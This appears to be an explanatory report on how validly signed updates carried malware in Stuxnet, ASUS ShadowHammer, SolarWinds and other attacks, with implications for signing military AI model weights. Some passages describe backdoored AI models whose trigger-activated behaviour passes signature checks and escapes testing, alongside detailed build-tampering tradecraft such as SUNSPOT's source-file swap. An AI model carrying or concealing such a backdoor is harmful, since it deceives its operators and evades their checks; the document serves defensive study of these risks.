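# How validly signed updates have carried malicious code, and what this means for signed military AI models

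## What a signature on a software update proves

Code signing means attaching a digital signature to software so that a device can check whose key signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Publishers sign operating systems, device drivers, mobile apps and firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), and many devices refuse an update whose signature fails the check. Publishers also distribute AI models as files, which they can sign in the same way.

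In several well-known attacks, the malicious file passed the signature check. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes the Stuxnet worm as written mainly to reprogram industrial control systems. The worm included a driver with a valid signature from the chip maker Realtek. In 2018 attackers distributed an altered copy of ASUS Live Update, the program that fetches updates for ASUS computers, signed with legitimate ASUS certificates. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, gives those certificates as part of the reason the attack went unnoticed for so long. In 2020 SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, signed versions of its Orion product that contained a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chooses). In 2023 the telephone-software company 3CX signed a compromised version of its desktop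 app. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers. According to *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security vendor CybelAngel, those packages came with valid signed build records, which state where, how and from what a file was built.

The signatures were genuine, so the attackers did not have to break any cryptography. A genuine signature can end up on a malicious file because of how publishers make signatures and how devices check them.

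### How the check works

A publisher first generates two linked numbers. One is the signing key (also called the private key), which the publisher keeps secret. The other is the public key, which anyone may have. A signature made with the signing key matches only that public key, and nobody has a practical way to work out the signing key from the public key.

To sign a release, the publisher first computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A common hash function produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-page script or a whole operating system, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. The publisher then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature, and sends out the file and signature together.

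The device that receives them computes the hash again from the file it has in hand. It then runs the signature check:

Verify(public key, hash, signature) = true

The public key in this expression is one the device has reason to accept as the publisher's. The device computes the hash itself, because anyone who altered the file could also have altered a hash that came with the download. The signature is the value the publisher attached. The function returns true only if the signature was made from that hash with the matching signing key.

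The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approves three families of algorithm for signing. RSA is the easiest to follow, and small numbers can show how it works. The publisher picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. The public key is n with the exponent 3, and the signing key is n with the exponent 7. (The exponents work as a pair because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.) If the hash of the file is 4, the publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The device raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which equals the hash it computed, so the file passes. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the signature would still give 4 and the check would fail.

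Anyone can split 33 into its primes and so find the signing key. The standard therefore requires n to be at least 2,048 bits long, which is more than 600 digits. Real systems also pad the hash in a prescribed way before the arithmetic. The signatures are secure only if the signing key stays secret.

NIST warns that a failed check shows only that the signature cannot be verified for that data with that key, not that the data are wrong. The check fails in the same way for a damaged download and a deliberate substitution, and the organisation that runs the device has to decide how to respond.

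### Certificates and timestamps

Checking a signature mathematically does not show who owns the key. Anybody can generate a key pair, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim to be the President of the United States. A code-signing certificate is a short document that ties a publisher's name to its public key. A certificate authority, a company or agency that vouches for identities, checks who the publisher is and then signs the certificate. The device checks the authority's signature on the certificate just as it checks the publisher's signature on the file. It may have to follow several certificates in a row until it reaches a public key that it already holds and trusts, known as a trust anchor.

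*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from NIST and the US National Security Agency, explains why trust anchors usually sit one or more steps above the keys that sign code. If a publisher's key is stolen, the certificate authority can revoke that publisher's certificate and issue another without replacing the anchor. Some firmware makers use no outside authority and install their own public key in the device at manufacture. Trust then depends only on possession of the signing key, and the paper warns that such a key is hard to replace later.

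The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and of software companies that rely on certificates, sets the rules for certificates used to sign publicly distributed software. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) state that a code-signing certificate identifies the publisher of software, not any particular software object. A publisher can therefore use one certificate to sign any number of files, including files the certificate authority has never seen. Since June 2023 the rules have also required publishers to keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware. This makes a key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls a computer with permission to request signatures can get files signed without copying the key.

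Software often stays in use after the certificate used to sign it expires. A publisher can deal with this by sending the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service that adds the current time and signs the result. A device can then accept the file years later if the timestamp falls within the period when the certificate was valid. According to the white paper, a timestamp also lets a device keep accepting files signed before a thief took the key. Revocation is a notice that a certificate or key should no longer be trusted, used when waiting for expiry would take too long.

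CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) reduced the maximum lifetime of certificates issued from 1 March 2026 from 39 months to 460 days. This gives a thief less time to sign new files with a stolen key. It does little about malicious files that are already signed and timestamped, and it does nothing to stop a publisher from signing a compromised file in the ordinary course of business.

### What a pass establishes

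If the signature check passes, the file on the device is identical to the file that was signed, and whoever signed it could use the signing key that matches the public key. If the certificate is also valid, a certificate authority has confirmed that the key belongs to the named publisher.

A valid signature shows that the publisher signed an update only if nobody else has the signing key. NIST attaches this condition to its conclusion that the owner of the key "really signed the message". In Stuxnet's case, somebody else did have the key, and the signature still verified exactly as it would have for a genuine Realtek driver.

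A pass leaves several other things unproven:

- The owner of the key may not have meant to sign the file. A thief who has the key, or an intruder who can slip a file into the queue for signing, gets a signature that no device can distinguish from an authorised one.
- The build may not have been clean. The publisher computes the hash from the finished file, so code that an attacker inserted during the build is already part of what the hash covers.
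- The content may not be safe. Cooper and colleagues list honest mistakes, poor controls and insiders, alongside intrusions, as ways in which an organisation comes to sign malicious code.
- The file may be out of date. An old version with a known weakness keeps its valid signature, which is why the white paper recommends signing the version number as well and having devices refuse anything older than what they already run.
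- The signer may have no business signing that kind of file. A device can hold keys or certificates that nobody intended for code signing, and it will accept whatever they sign.

The assurance a signature gives beyond the mathematical check depends on what the signer did before signing. An app store operator typically vets each app to some degree, then signs it with the store's own key. A company that sells desktop software signs its own programs, and the maker of the operating system that accepts the signature does not examine them. The device performs much the same check in both cases.

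### The six stages of a release

A file is signed fairly late in the release process, which has six stages, from the first line of code or the first training example to a running system.

1. Source or training data. Programmers write source code and bring in components that other people wrote. The developers of an AI model collect the text, images or sensor recordings from which it will learn.
2. Build or training run. The build pipeline, meaning the machines and scripts that do this work, turns source code into a finished file. For a model, the training run turns data into model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.
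3. Testing. Staff try out the result. They may sign trial versions with separate test keys, which devices in the field should not accept.
4. Signing. One or more approvers examine the release and submit it, and the signing system checks their approvals and signs with the production key.
5. Delivery. The file travels through an update server, an app store, a public package registry or a disk that somebody carries by hand.
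6. Loading. The device runs the signature check and then installs or runs the file.

Organisations do not always follow this order. The CA/Browser Forum's rules allow publishers to sign at any point in development or distribution, and devices may check a signature on download, at installation or each time the program runs.

The five attacks entered at two of the six stages. Security Affairs, a trade news site, reports that the ASUS attackers tampered with a legitimate program first compiled in 2015, so the change came after the build. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, records that the SolarWinds intruders got the company's signature on their code by injecting it into Orion's development process. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) traces the TanStack attack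 to weaknesses in the project's automated build service and reports that the first and last malicious versions were six minutes apart.

| Attack | Stage where the malicious code entered | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Signing | Attackers used Realtek's key to sign a driver of their own |
| ASUS Live Update (2018) | Signing | Attackers altered a finished ASUS program and got it out under a valid ASUS signature |
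| SolarWinds Orion (2020) | Build | Attackers inserted code during the build, and SolarWinds signed the result |
| 3CX (2023) | Build | Attackers reached the build machines, and 3CX signed the result |
| TanStack (2026) | Build | Attackers ran code inside the project's release pipeline, and the packages came out with valid build records |

None of the five entered at delivery or loading, the two stages that a signature protects. If someone swaps a file on an update server or changes it on its way to the device, the hash changes and the file fails the check unless they can also produce a new signature. The check doesn't detect alterations made before signing, and the signature then protects them from later changes along with the rest of the file.

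MITRE ATT&CK's entry describes the abuse of code signing as hard to block with preventive controls, because the technique relies on features of the system working as designed. That seems right for the receiving device, which can check only the file, the signature and the certificate. The publisher can do more. Cooper and colleagues recommend that organisations consider requiring two people to approve each signature, have different staff run the signing system and submit code, isolate the signing machines from other networks and review the logs for unusual key use. These measures would mainly help against theft or misuse of a key. They do less against a compromised build, because authorised people submit the file through the proper channel, believing it to be sound.

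### Model weights as signed files

Model weights are stored as one or more files, often very large, and can be signed like any other file. The NIST standard applies to stored data of every kind and lists both data storage and software distribution among its uses. The CA/Browser Forum defines code as "a contiguous set of bits" that has been or can be signed, and weights fit that definition. A developer can hash a weights file and sign the hash, and a device can run the same Verify function before it loads the model. The hash of a file of several hundred gigabytes is the same length as the hash of a small program, although it takes longer to compute.

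The rules around the signature may differ for armed forces. US federal agencies must follow NIST's standard when protecting sensitive unclassified information, but the standard exempts information covered by a provision of Title 10, the body of US law on the military. The Forum's rules do not cover organisations that run their own certificate authority purely for internal use, which would probably include a defence ministry that issued certificates only for its own devices. In either case the mathematics would be the same, and a valid signature would still mean that the weights were signed with a particular key.

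A signed model fails the check if someone replaces the approved weights on the way to a vehicle or a headquarters, or changes a single number among billions. The check does not detect a backdoor that the model learned from its training data. A particular phrase or image, called the trigger, activates the backdoor. The developer would hash and sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and every device would accept them.

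## Signing malware with a vendor's own key: Stuxnet and ASUS

An attacker who can use a publisher's signing key can give a malicious file a genuine signature without having to get code into anything the publisher is building. The attackers behind Stuxnet did this with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies, and the attackers behind the ASUS operation did it with ASUS's certificates.

An attacker can either copy a vendor's signing key or take over a machine that holds it. Some vendors have kept the key in a file on an ordinary computer. An intruder who can read that file can copy the key and use it on any computer to sign anything until the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. The vendor's systems will have no record of those signatures.

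An intruder can sign malware on the publisher's signing machine without copying the key. The intruder needs continued access to the machine, each signature may leave a trace in its logs, and the publisher can stop further signing by shutting the intruder out. The device that checks the signature can't distinguish it from one made with a stolen key.

### Stuxnet's drivers

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It looked for Windows computers running Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program the small controllers that run industrial machinery. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, published by the security company Symantec, reports about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

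The worm installed two drivers on each infected computer. A driver is a program that Windows loads into its kernel, the core of the operating system, normally to operate a piece of hardware. Code in the kernel can monitor and alter what other programs do. One driver loaded each time the computer started and inserted the worm into chosen programs, including the Step 7 manager. The other hid the worm's files from anyone who browsed an infected USB drive.

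The earliest Stuxnet sample Symantec found dates from June 2009, and its drivers were unsigned. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed a driver with a valid certificate belonging to Realtek. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010. On 17 July another security company, ESET, found a new driver signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron Technology, a second Taiwanese hardware maker.

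The loading driver seems to have been finished more than a year before it was signed. Chappell's independent analysis, *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader*, uses the driver's timestamps to date its build to 2 January 2009 and its signing to 26 January 2010. (Symantec dates the signing a day earlier, possibly because of time zones.) The attackers built and signed the hiding driver on the day they signed the loading driver. Chappell finds it unsurprising that signing had to wait until a stolen certificate was available. He also hypothesizes that the attackers may have obtained the loading driver ready-made from another developer, since it can load any malware into any program and shares little of the style of the rest of the worm.

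ESET's Bureau (2010) gives the build date of the newer JMicron driver as 14 July 2010, almost a month after VirusBlokAda's report and two days before Verisign revoked the Realtek certificate. If the date is right, the attackers were working on this driver before the revocation, but build dates are weak evidence because an attacker can write any date into a file before signing it. Bureau could not tell whether the attackers changed certificates because the first had been exposed or used different certificates for different attacks.

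### What the signature contributed

The signatures did not spread the worm. Stuxnet moved between computers by other means:

- A flaw in the way Windows handled shortcut files ran the worm when somebody merely opened a folder on an infected USB drive.
- A flaw in the Windows printing service, and an older one in the service that shares files, carried it across local networks.
- A password built into Siemens's WinCC software, which was the same for every customer, let it into WinCC databases.
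- It copied itself into Step 7 project files, so that an engineer who opened a project also started the worm.

Two more Windows flaws gave the worm the administrator rights it needed to install drivers, so it was already running with high privileges by the time Windows loaded the drivers. Microsoft had not yet patched four of the flaws when Stuxnet exploited them.

The drivers could probably have loaded without signatures. Symantec found that Stuxnet shut itself down on 64-bit computers, and Chappell points out that 32-bit Windows did not require every kernel driver to be signed, although it did note when a signature was missing. The signatures made the drivers look ordinary, and Symantec says the attackers needed them to avoid suspicion.

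A signature could also help the drivers get past antivirus software. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras of signed malicious software on Windows, reports that antivirus programs often skip signed files. To test how much weight the programs gave to a signature, the researchers took five recent unsigned samples of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) and copied onto each the signatures from two unrelated legitimate programs. These signatures did not match the files and should have failed any check. Even so, 34 antivirus products that had detected the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered copies, and the average detection rate fell by 20.7%. The test took place years after Stuxnet, but it shows how a signature can make a file less likely to be inspected. A signature that matched its file would presumably have worked at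 least as well.

Symantec's infection figures can't be used to separate the effect of the signature from that of the new ways of spreading. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the infections that Symantec could trace to a version. It was compiled about five weeks after the January signing and was the first to use the shortcut flaw. Symantec says the June 2009 version spread less because it had fewer ways to copy itself, but warns that it recovered few samples of that version.

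Chappell notes that the driver that loaded the malware did not control any device. Windows would not reject it for that, because it was signed with a chip maker's certificate, which identified only the publisher.

Stuxnet also brought its own drivers rather than arriving as an update from Realtek or JMicron. Symantec thought a contractor or an insider might have carried the worm into the target organisation, perhaps on a removable drive. Stuxnet is therefore a precedent for the theft of signing keys, but it offers no evidence about how well a vendor's update servers resist attack.

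### Theories about the Realtek and JMicron keys

Nobody has established how the attackers obtained the two keys. Symantec suggested that, because the two companies are close together, someone may have physically entered both premises and stolen the keys, but it labelled the whole scenario as speculation. Bureau observed that both companies had offices in Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan. He thought the attackers had either stolen the certificates or bought them from someone who had.

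Kaspersky's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates*, a short post published the day after ESET's discovery, suggested that a credential-stealing trojan such as Zeus might instead have infected both companies and collected their certificates along with other data. The criminals behind it could then have sold the certificates or used them to sign Stuxnet's drivers. If so, the companies' shared location was a coincidence, and a remote attacker could have stolen a certificate from a publisher anywhere.

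These theories all assume that someone stole the keys, but the signatures would look the same if an intruder had submitted the drivers to the companies' own signing machines. Kim and colleagues found legitimate files signed with the Realtek certificate both before and after Stuxnet's driver was signed. Realtek evidently kept using the certificate, which would fit either explanation.

Symantec was similarly careful about who wrote the worm. It described possible links to Jewish history in a folder name found in one driver and in a number in the worm that can be read as a date. But it warned readers not to draw conclusions from either, since the attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else.

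### The altered ASUS updater

The ASUS attackers used the vendor's update system as well as its signature. ASUS installs Live Update on most of its computers to update firmware, drivers and applications, according to *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions. Kaspersky (2019) says the attack lasted at least from June to November 2018. The company discovered it on 29 January 2019, briefed ASUS two days later and made it public on 25 March.

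Kaspersky's follow-up technical report of April 2019, *Operation ShadowHammer*, describes how the attackers made the files. They started from a genuine ASUS program compiled in March 2015, overwrote part of the data in it with their own code, and changed a small piece of the program to run that code. In the earliest versions they replaced the program's main function. Some time between the end of July and September 2018 they moved the change to a less conspicuous routine, which Kaspersky thinks they did to avoid detection. Kaspersky found the original file to compare with the altered one, which the attackers had kept exactly the same size.

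Changing the program broke ASUS's original signature, so the attackers had to sign the program again. They used two genuine ASUS certificates, which ASUS had also used to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. The first expired on 1 August 2018, in the middle of the operation, and Kaspersky infers that this is why the attackers needed a second.

None of the signatures had a timestamp. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers left it out to hide when they were working. Without a timestamp, files signed with the first certificate would have failed a strict check once that certificate expired in August, which is consistent with the attackers' move to the second certificate.

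ASUS's official update servers then delivered the files. eWeek's *Asus Confirms Attack Against Update Tool That Exposed Users to Risk* quotes a statement in which ASUS described a sophisticated attack on its Live Update servers. With both the servers and the certificates, the attackers could send a signed file to any ASUS customer whose computer asked for updates. Without the certificates, their files would have failed a signature check, and without the servers, they would have had to find their own way onto each computer, as Stuxnet's creators did.

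Kaspersky found the malicious code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users and collected 230 distinct samples. The full number of victims is unknown. Kaspersky estimated in March 2019 that the attack may have affected more than a million people, while CERT-EU estimated that around 500,000 computers might have been affected. ASUS referred in its statement to a small number of devices, but it may have meant only those the attackers were targeting.

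### A list of 600 targets

The altered updater did almost nothing on most of these computers. Every network adapter has an identifier called a MAC address, which the manufacturer normally assigns. The malicious code read the addresses of all the adapters in the computer, hashed each one and compared the results with a table stored in the updater. If it found a match, it contacted the attackers' server to download and run a second program. Otherwise, it only wrote three dates to a small settings file.

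Kaspersky recovered 14 different tables, the shortest with 8 entries and the longest with 307. Some entries appeared in all of them. Because the tables contained hashes, nobody could read the targets straight out of the file, but the researchers worked out the original addresses, more than 600 in all. (A MAC address is short, and public lists show which manufacturer uses which range, so it is feasible to try the possibilities until the hashes match.)

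A few addresses belonged to virtual adapters found on many computers, such as one created by VMware, a program for running one operating system inside another. For these, the attackers also required a match on the address of the computer's real network card. They evidently knew their targets in some detail. Kaspersky could not say who the targets were or how the attackers had collected the addresses.

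The figure of 600 counts addresses on the lists, not computers that received the second program. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue entry *ShadowHammer* says that the attackers deployed the second program on at least 600 systems, but Kaspersky's published evidence for the number is the addresses it extracted from the files.

This selectivity made the attack hard to discover. If between 500,000 and a million computers received the altered updater, at most about one in 800 was on the list. An analyst who ran the file on a computer that was not on the list would have seen no download and no contact with the attackers' server. Antivirus programs that look for suspicious behaviour had little to detect, and a signature check showed ASUS as the signer. A backdoor in an AI model could be hard to find for the same reason, if it responds only to a trigger that the testers do not try.

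Kaspersky thinks that two users may have seen the attack in progress more than four months before its own researchers found it. In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a screenshot of an "ASUS Critical Update" that had no name or version number. Other people in the discussion sent a suspicious file to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus products. According to Kaspersky, the file was not one of the malicious ones, and the person who uploaded it had probably sent the genuine Live Update program by mistake. In September another user reported a nameless critical update with a release date of March 2015, and ASUS's account suggested scanning for viruses.

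A signature does not cover the clues that these users reported. Somebody comparing the files on the update servers with ASUS's list of releases might have asked why the servers were offering customers a program from 2015 as an urgent update. Kaspersky recommends that software companies scan their products for injected code even after signing them. For ASUS, the scan would have needed to include the files on the update servers, since the malicious versions may never have passed through the company's normal production process.

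### Copied key or misused machine at ASUS

CNCF's entry concludes that the attackers appear to have had access to ASUS's signing key. Kaspersky says, more cautiously, that the attackers most likely either obtained a copy of the certificates or abused a system on ASUS's network that had them installed.

The legitimate ASUS programs that Kaspersky examined used an extended validation (EV) certificate, but none of the malicious samples did. Authorities that issue EV certificates investigate applicants more strictly and, even in 2018, required them to keep the signing key in a hardware device. Kaspersky believes that the attackers had no access to the device that ASUS used to sign its production software.

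Hardware of this kind is designed so that the key cannot be copied out. The device generates the key and stores it in a protected chip. To sign a release, the publisher's computer sends the release's hash to the device, which computes the signature and returns it. An intruder who takes over the computer can copy everything on its disk without finding the key. Small publishers can use a USB token, while large ones use a hardware security module, a bigger device that can serve many signing requests.

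The ASUS case offers indirect evidence that this protection worked. The attackers may never have tried to use the EV certificate, because the ordinary ones were easier to reach. Kaspersky also says it does not know of every file they signed. Still, an EV signature would have made the updater look more like a normal ASUS release, so attackers who had one available would probably have used it.

The certificates could also have revealed the attack. In February 2019 ASUS sent Kaspersky an archive of all its Live Update tools from 2018 onwards. None was infected, and all were signed with different certificates from the attackers'. If the computers had accepted only updates signed with the certificates ASUS used for Live Update, they would have rejected the malicious versions. A computer that accepts any valid certificate in the company's name is only as safe as the company's least protected key.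 ASUS was slow to stop using the compromised certificates and released new software signed with one of them a month after Kaspersky's warning.

A hardware device will sign whatever hash an authorised computer sends, so a publisher also needs to control who may request a signature. In *Targeting the Extended Supply Chain* (2021), a post on Stuxnet, Mark Cooper recommends systems that require several people to present smart cards before the device will sign. Cooper, who founded a company that sells services for managing keys and certificates, adds that using such a system is harder than finding one.

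Storing the signing key in hardware does not prevent a publisher from signing a program that already contains malicious code. Kaspersky found signed malware from three other vendors in Asia, including video-game companies, and believes the same attackers had compromised all three. The malicious code was part of newly compiled programs, and the researchers traced it to an altered linker, the tool that joins the pieces of a program together during a build. The linker replaced a standard component with a malicious one only when the program's name matched the attackers' target.

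Kaspersky attributes the whole series of attacks to a group it calls ShadowPad, after a backdoor it first reported in 2017. It found an updated version of that backdoor on the network of one company it worked with, and similarities between the code in the games and the code in the ASUS updater. It also found an encryption routine that appears in PlugX, a backdoor popular with Chinese-speaking groups, but did not consider this strong evidence of a link with PlugX's creators.

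### How often attackers use other people's keys

Stuxnet and the ASUS attack were elaborate operations, but ordinary criminals use stolen signatures too. Kim and colleagues studied the practice across Windows malware, using data from Symantec's security products on 10.9 million computers. About 70 million files in the data had set off an antivirus alert, and roughly one in 67 of those had a signature.

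After removing adware, similar nuisances and files with incomplete records, the researchers had 153,853 signed samples. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it and very few of those described it as merely unwanted. Of the 325 files that met this test, 136 had malformed signatures, usually because somebody had copied them from another program. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates.

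To find stolen keys among the 111 certificates, Kim and colleagues checked whether each had also been used to sign harmless programs. A criminal who obtains a certificate to distribute malware has no obvious reason to sign harmless programs with it, so if a certificate had been used for both, the researchers suspected that a legitimate owner and a thief were both using its key. They found 75 such certificates and judged that 72 were compromised.

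The remaining three certificates came from developers whose computers had caught a virus called Induc. It infected the compiler for Delphi, a programming language, and the compiler then added the virus to every program it built. The developers signed these programs in good faith. The researchers counted 93,016 infected computers, of which 180 had Delphi compilers, or about 517 infected computers for each one with a compiler. They concluded that criminals had obtained 27 more certificates directly from the certificate authorities, by impersonating real companies or setting up shell companies, and they left nine unexplained.

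They also wrote to 23 of the publishers whose certificates seemed to be compromised. Eight answered, all confirming that they had used the certificates for their own software. Only three already knew about the abuse. One said that its key may have been stolen because every developer in the company had access to the machines that stored it.

The total of 325 is a low estimate. Requiring only 10 antivirus products to agree raises it to 587 malicious files, and requiring only five raises it to 1,136. The earliest case in the data dates from 2003, several years before Stuxnet.

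The estimate of 72 compromised certificates is less certain and could be too high, because criminals can also buy certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) investigated four leading vendors in an underground trade in certificates for signing Windows software. If a buyer used one of these certificates to sign a few harmless programs as well as malware, the 2017 method would wrongly count it as compromised, as if a thief were sharing the key with its owner.

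Zhao, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, in February 2026. They collected more than three million signed malicious files from a public malware repository and a security company. They classed a certificate as stolen if the certificate authority's published reason for revoking it was "key compromise". They then extended the label to other certificates that had been used to sign malware and had the same key or nearly the same holder's name.

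| | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed malicious files | 325 | 3,216,113, including adware and other unwanted programs |
| Antivirus products that had to flag a file | At least 20 | At least 3 |
| Abused certificates from recognised authorities | 111 | 23,252 |
| Certificates classed as compromised or stolen | 72 | 284 |
| Certificates without a known type of abuse | 9 | 22,650 |

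The two sets of figures are not comparable as rates. Zhao and colleagues could classify fewer than 3% of the certificates from recognised authorities, because most authorities had either not revoked the certificate or not said why. Their data could therefore contain far more than 284 stolen keys. Their category also includes cases where the attacker gained access to the publisher's signing machine, so it does not show how often thieves copied the key itself.

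They do find that the problem has grown, with four times as many malware samples signed with certificates from legitimate authorities in 2017–2023 as in 2010–2016. Some of that rise may come from how they gathered the files, since one of their two sources starts only in 2020. The more recent thefts they mention include a 2022 compromise of certificates at the chip designer NVIDIA.

Storing signing keys in hardware has become more common over the same period. An industry group of certificate authorities included it in the minimum requirements it published in late 2016, and Microsoft told authorities to comply from February 2017. Kim and colleagues checked the policies of the ten largest authorities that year and found that only one, Certum, followed the requirements. Zhao and colleagues call hardware storage the industry standard and one of the notable improvements since 2017. They blame the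 remaining problems mainly on authorities that issue certificates to impostors or fail to act against abuse.

Extended validation (EV) certificates, which require stricter identity checks, can also end up with criminals. Zhao and colleagues linked a group of 13 certificates, all used to sign malware, to a single holder. About 60% of them were EV certificates, but the study does not establish how the malware writers were able to use them.

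In the 2026 study, 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless files after the theft, which suggests that their owners had not noticed it. Malware signed with a stolen key was first detected on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days when criminals had obtained a certificate using a real company's identity and 39 days when they had used an invented identity.

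Kim and colleagues proposed that signing tools log every signature and report it to the certificate's owner, along with the time and the requester's network address. This could expose an intruder who uses the publisher's signing machine. It would work less well against a copied key, because a thief can sign with a tool that sends no reports.

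## Changing the code before the vendor signs it: SolarWinds and 3CX

The attackers altered SolarWinds' Orion software while the company was building it from source code, so they did not need its signing key. Because SolarWinds then signed the malicious updates itself in ordinary releases, a log of every signature would probably not have exposed the attack. In 2023 a different group got into the build machines at 3CX.

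Changing the code before the vendor signs it leaves fewer clues than signing a file with somebody else's key. Some ASUS customers had noticed an update with no name, which was signed with a certificate that ASUS did not use for that program. SolarWinds customers received real Orion updates from the company's own website, with the expected version numbers, and only the added code was out of place.

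### How SUNSPOT altered the Orion build

The attackers ran a tool called SUNSPOT on a SolarWinds build server. It inserted a backdoor called SUNBURST into the updates that customers received for Orion, the software that organisations use to monitor their servers and networks.

A build server runs a compiler, which translates the source files that programmers write into a program that a computer can run. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security companies that investigated the attack, explains how the tool gave the compiler an altered source file:

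1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server started. Once a second it went through the list of running programs, looking for MSBuild, Microsoft's standard build tool.
2. When it found MSBuild, it read the instructions that MSBuild had received, to see whether the project was Orion. It left other projects alone.
3. It computed the hash of one Orion source file to confirm that this was the version the attackers had prepared for. It also hashed its own replacement file to confirm that the replacement was intact.
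4. If both hashes matched, it saved a copy of the original file and put the replacement in its place under the same name. The compiler then read the replacement like any other source file.
5. When MSBuild finished, SUNSPOT put the original back and deleted the spare copy.

The two hash comparisons protected the attackers against a failed build. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the source file in the meantime, the replacement might no longer have fitted the rest of the program, causing a compiler error. Programmers would have investigated the error and might have found the intruders.

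The attackers took other precautions for the same reason. They switched off compiler warnings around their added lines so that nothing unusual appeared in the build logs. They started the backdoor from an existing Orion function and made the program ignore any error if the backdoor failed to start. They also built in a way to stop SUNSPOT that let it finish any swap in progress before it exited. Killing it halfway through a swap could have left the altered file on the server.

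CrowdStrike concludes that the attackers understood Orion's build process before they wrote SUNSPOT. SolarWinds found that the attackers had been inside its development environment and email for at least nine months before they first tried to change a build, and that they had copied files that probably contained Orion source code.

### What a source code review would have seen

Software companies store source code in a repository, a database that keeps every version of each file and records who changed it. Programmers often review one another's changes there before a release. SolarWinds reported, about five months into its investigation, that the attackers had not modified its repository. They injected the backdoor into the Orion source code, as Krebs on Security (2021) describes, but only into the temporary copy on the build server.

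A reviewer who read every line in the repository would therefore have found only clean code, and so would an automated scanner. Even someone who logged on to the build server after the build finished would have seen the original file back in its place.

The finished program still contained the backdoor. When CrowdStrike decompiled the program, turning it back into readable source code, the result closely resembled what the attackers had inserted. Anyone who compared the decompiled program with the repository should have found a block of code that the repository did not contain. But that comparison is laborious for a large product, and the attackers had disguised their work. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), in which the security company FireEye disclosed the attack, describes misleading variable names and network traffic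 that imitated a legitimate Orion feature.

After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

An AI developer could miss tampering in the same way if its reviewers examined the stored training data but not the copy used for training.

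Independent testing of the finished product might not have found the backdoor either. In written answers that its lawyers sent to the Senate Intelligence Committee, SolarWinds said it did not believe that testing under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, would have revealed SUNBURST (Merrigan and Phillips, 2021). Orion was tested at a level that does not include deep penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. The US Defense Department also runs its own tests before it approves a product for its networks. SolarWinds could not say whether those would have found the backdoor, because it did not know the department's detailed test plans.

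SolarWinds had not submitted any of the three infected versions to either set of testers. An evaluation can take up to a year, so only some versions go through one. An earlier edition of Orion for the federal government had passed both sets of tests, but those tests could not detect code that a later update added.

### The timeline from first access to disclosure

Early accounts date the first break-in to September 2019. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) dates the earliest suspicious activity to that month, and TechTarget puts the breach on 4 September. Investigators later found signs of the attackers from January 2019. Merrigan and Phillips say the attackers may have arrived even earlier, because SolarWinds had no data from before that month.

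The investigators could not establish how the attackers first got in. They narrowed the likely routes to exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, and tricking an employee into giving up a password.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest unauthorised access that investigators found |
| September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity in the company's first timeline |
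| October 2019 | SolarWinds releases an Orion version containing the attackers' test changes |
| 20 February 2020 | Attackers start inserting SUNBURST into Orion builds |
| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs a file containing SUNBURST |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the infected versions |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove their code from the build environment |
| 8 December 2020 | FireEye announces that it has been the victim of a hack |
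| 11 December 2020 | The FBI telephones SolarWinds |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about SUNBURST |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings |

The attackers used the October 2019 version as a rehearsal. According to Krebs on Security, SolarWinds sent customers an update that contained the test code. The attackers therefore knew four months before inserting the backdoor that their changes could pass through the whole release process unnoticed.

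The attackers removed their code in June 2020, which kept the backdoor out of later builds and took away evidence that SolarWinds might have found. Updates that the company had already signed still passed signature checks, and customers who had installed one still had the backdoor.

In January 2021 SolarWinds said that two earlier customer reports of suspicious activity might, with hindsight, have been connected to the SUNBURST backdoor. It had investigated the first report with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. It investigated the second in November 2020 and again did not find the backdoor.

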